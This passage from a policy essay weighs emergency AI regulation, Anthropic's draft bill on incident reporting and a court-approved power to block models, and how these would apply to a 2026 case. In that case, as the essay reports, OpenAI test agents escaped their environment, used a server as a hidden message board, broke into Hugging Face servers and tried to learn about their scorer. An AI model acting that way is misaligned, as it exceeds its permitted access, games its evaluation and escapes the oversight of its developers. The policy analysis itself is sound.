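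Their case for spending is weaker. They say governments should put "almost unlimited" money and political effort into keeping their options open, because even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would repay the cost many times over. The same reasoning would justify almost any programme that might help, including programmes that contradict one another, so a government can't use it to decide what to fund. It also leaves out who receives the money.

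Winter and Bullock argue that even people who want stricter rules should support their list because it is politically realistic. But events since April suggest that Congress struggles to pass even modest measures. The federal reporting proposal also shows the risk of building capacity through executive action, since officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it. And a periodic email would have been too slow for June 2026, when OpenAI had about two weeks between its alert and the attack on Hugging Face.

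### When waiting is also a choice

Some harms can't be prevented or undone if a government acts late. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) gives two examples that don't involve an accident. Once a company releases a model whose files anyone can download, nobody can recall the copies, and attackers can strip out its safeguards. The government also loses control of advanced chips once a company exports them. Defences can also take longer to build than the threat takes to appear. Software companies could, within weeks, patch many of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found, but governments would need far longer to stockpile protective equipment or set up a system for detecting new pathogens. In such cases, a legislature that keeps deliberating in effect allows the release, the export or the gap in its defences.

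The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it answers anyone who treats delay as neutral. It becomes dangerous when someone applies it to AI in general. A rough calculation shows what a sponsor who claims urgency has to establish:

expected cost of waiting = months of delay × chance of the harm each month × size of the loss × share of the risk the measure would remove

If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 200 each month and a measure would halve it, the expected harm from delaying the measure six months is 1.5 percent of the loss the disaster would cause. That could be a great deal if the disaster is a pandemic. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones for most AI risks. But the share of the risk that a measure would remove doesn't depend on how frightening the harm is. If the measure would remove none of the risk, delaying it does no expected harm, even if the disaster would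 be irreversible.

Winter and Bullock warn that regulation, too, is harder to reverse than people expect, so a permanent rule passed to prevent an irreversible harm may replace one lasting mistake with another. The most defensible emergency measure is therefore a temporary one that keeps the choice open. A 90-day delay on publishing a particular model's files would burden its developer, but the developer could still publish them afterwards.

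Leicht and Phillips-Robins are as worried about overreaction as about delay. In June 2026 the Trump administration, which had first favoured voluntary testing, abruptly stopped access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model. They fear that an unprepared government will have no options between a crackdown and inaction, and they want it to build its testing capacity without waiting for Congress. Acting without Congress is reasonable for hiring and voluntary tests, but harder to accept for the limits on chip exports that they also discuss, which would impose costs on companies and foreign buyers without a new vote.

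Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* calls a global citizens' assembly the right approach if there were a few years to spare, but concedes that "we may not have that much time". A shortage of time is a reason to start consulting people now, but it doesn't show that every measure must pass before they have answered. The July break-in gives little support to such haste, because the damage was recoverable.

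### A reporting duty and a power to block

Two measures in Anthropic's draft bill show how the practices work together. One would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and the other would let the government stop the release or use of a model. According to CNA, outside evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would also have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

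The power to block has a long list of conditions. All of these would have to be true:

- the risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control
- it threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- it is foreseeable and imminent
- the Commerce Department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to act, and the judge agrees

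The July incident would have met the condition on the source of the risk, since it was a cyberattack by agents that had escaped their test environment, but it fell far short of the condition on size. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and nobody died or suffered a reported injury. Even if each server had cost a million dollars to repair, which seems very high, the total would be $41 million, about 4 percent of the threshold. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

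But the draft also covers risk, not only harm that has already occurred. A government lawyer could argue that the same agents might have attacked a hospital or a bank. To persuade a judge, the lawyer would need evidence that such an attack was imminent, and METR's finding that the agents were trying to learn about their scorer is evidence against that. The request would have failed anyway because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until a week after it had ended, so an order could only have stopped later runs.

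Whether the reporting duty would have applied depends on how the draft defines a critical safety incident. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft mirrors language in California laws, including SB 53. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A broader duty could apply whenever agents in a test communicate or reach the internet without permission.

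| Date in 2026 | What happened | Duty using SB 53's definition | Broader reporting duty | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff trace an alert to agents using a server as a message board | Probably not | Yes | No |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Doubtful | Yes, once OpenAI notices | Almost certainly not |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | Doubtful | Report due within the deadline | Almost certainly not |

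The broader duty is the only one that would clearly have produced a warning before the attack. Others have asked for something similar. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report promptly when they lose control of autonomous agents. The National Law Review reports that House Democrats have asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. So a group could fairly cite the July incident in support of a duty to report near misses, provided it had published the wording and explained that a report helps only if someone reads it and acts. The duty should be permanent, with a review after two years to check whether the agency has received useful warnings or thousands of trivial ones.

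The group could not fairly cite July as grounds for the power to block. It would need other evidence, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. It could also cite what happened to Anthropic. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the company halted access to two of its models on 12 June because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July, the day after officials lifted the restrictions. The government can evidently already stop a model without showing anything like a billion dollars of damage. The draft would require a judge's approval and bar every other department from suspending a model. Those are sensible protections against arbitrary orders. Anthropic has just been through one, so it has an obvious interest in these protections, and it should state that interest when it promotes the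 bill.

The draft would also override state laws on incident reporting, including California's. Winter and Bullock think federal law should displace state law only after Congress has decided on a federal approach to the same problem, which the draft does offer. But if the draft defines an incident as narrowly as SB 53 does, states could no longer adopt the broader reporting duty that would have helped in June.

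It would be a mistake to lower the thresholds, as some supporters will want, so that the power to block covers an event like the July break-in. A power triggered by any unauthorised intrusion would also have covered Anthropic's accidents that spring and summer, and would let officials stop a widely used model over a badly configured test. A narrower power would suit those cases better. An agency could order a developer to suspend the particular test, for perhaps 14 days at a time, until the developer showed that it had fixed the security flaw. On 27 June such an order would have stopped the run that OpenAI's staff allowed to continue, without affecting people using ChatGPT.
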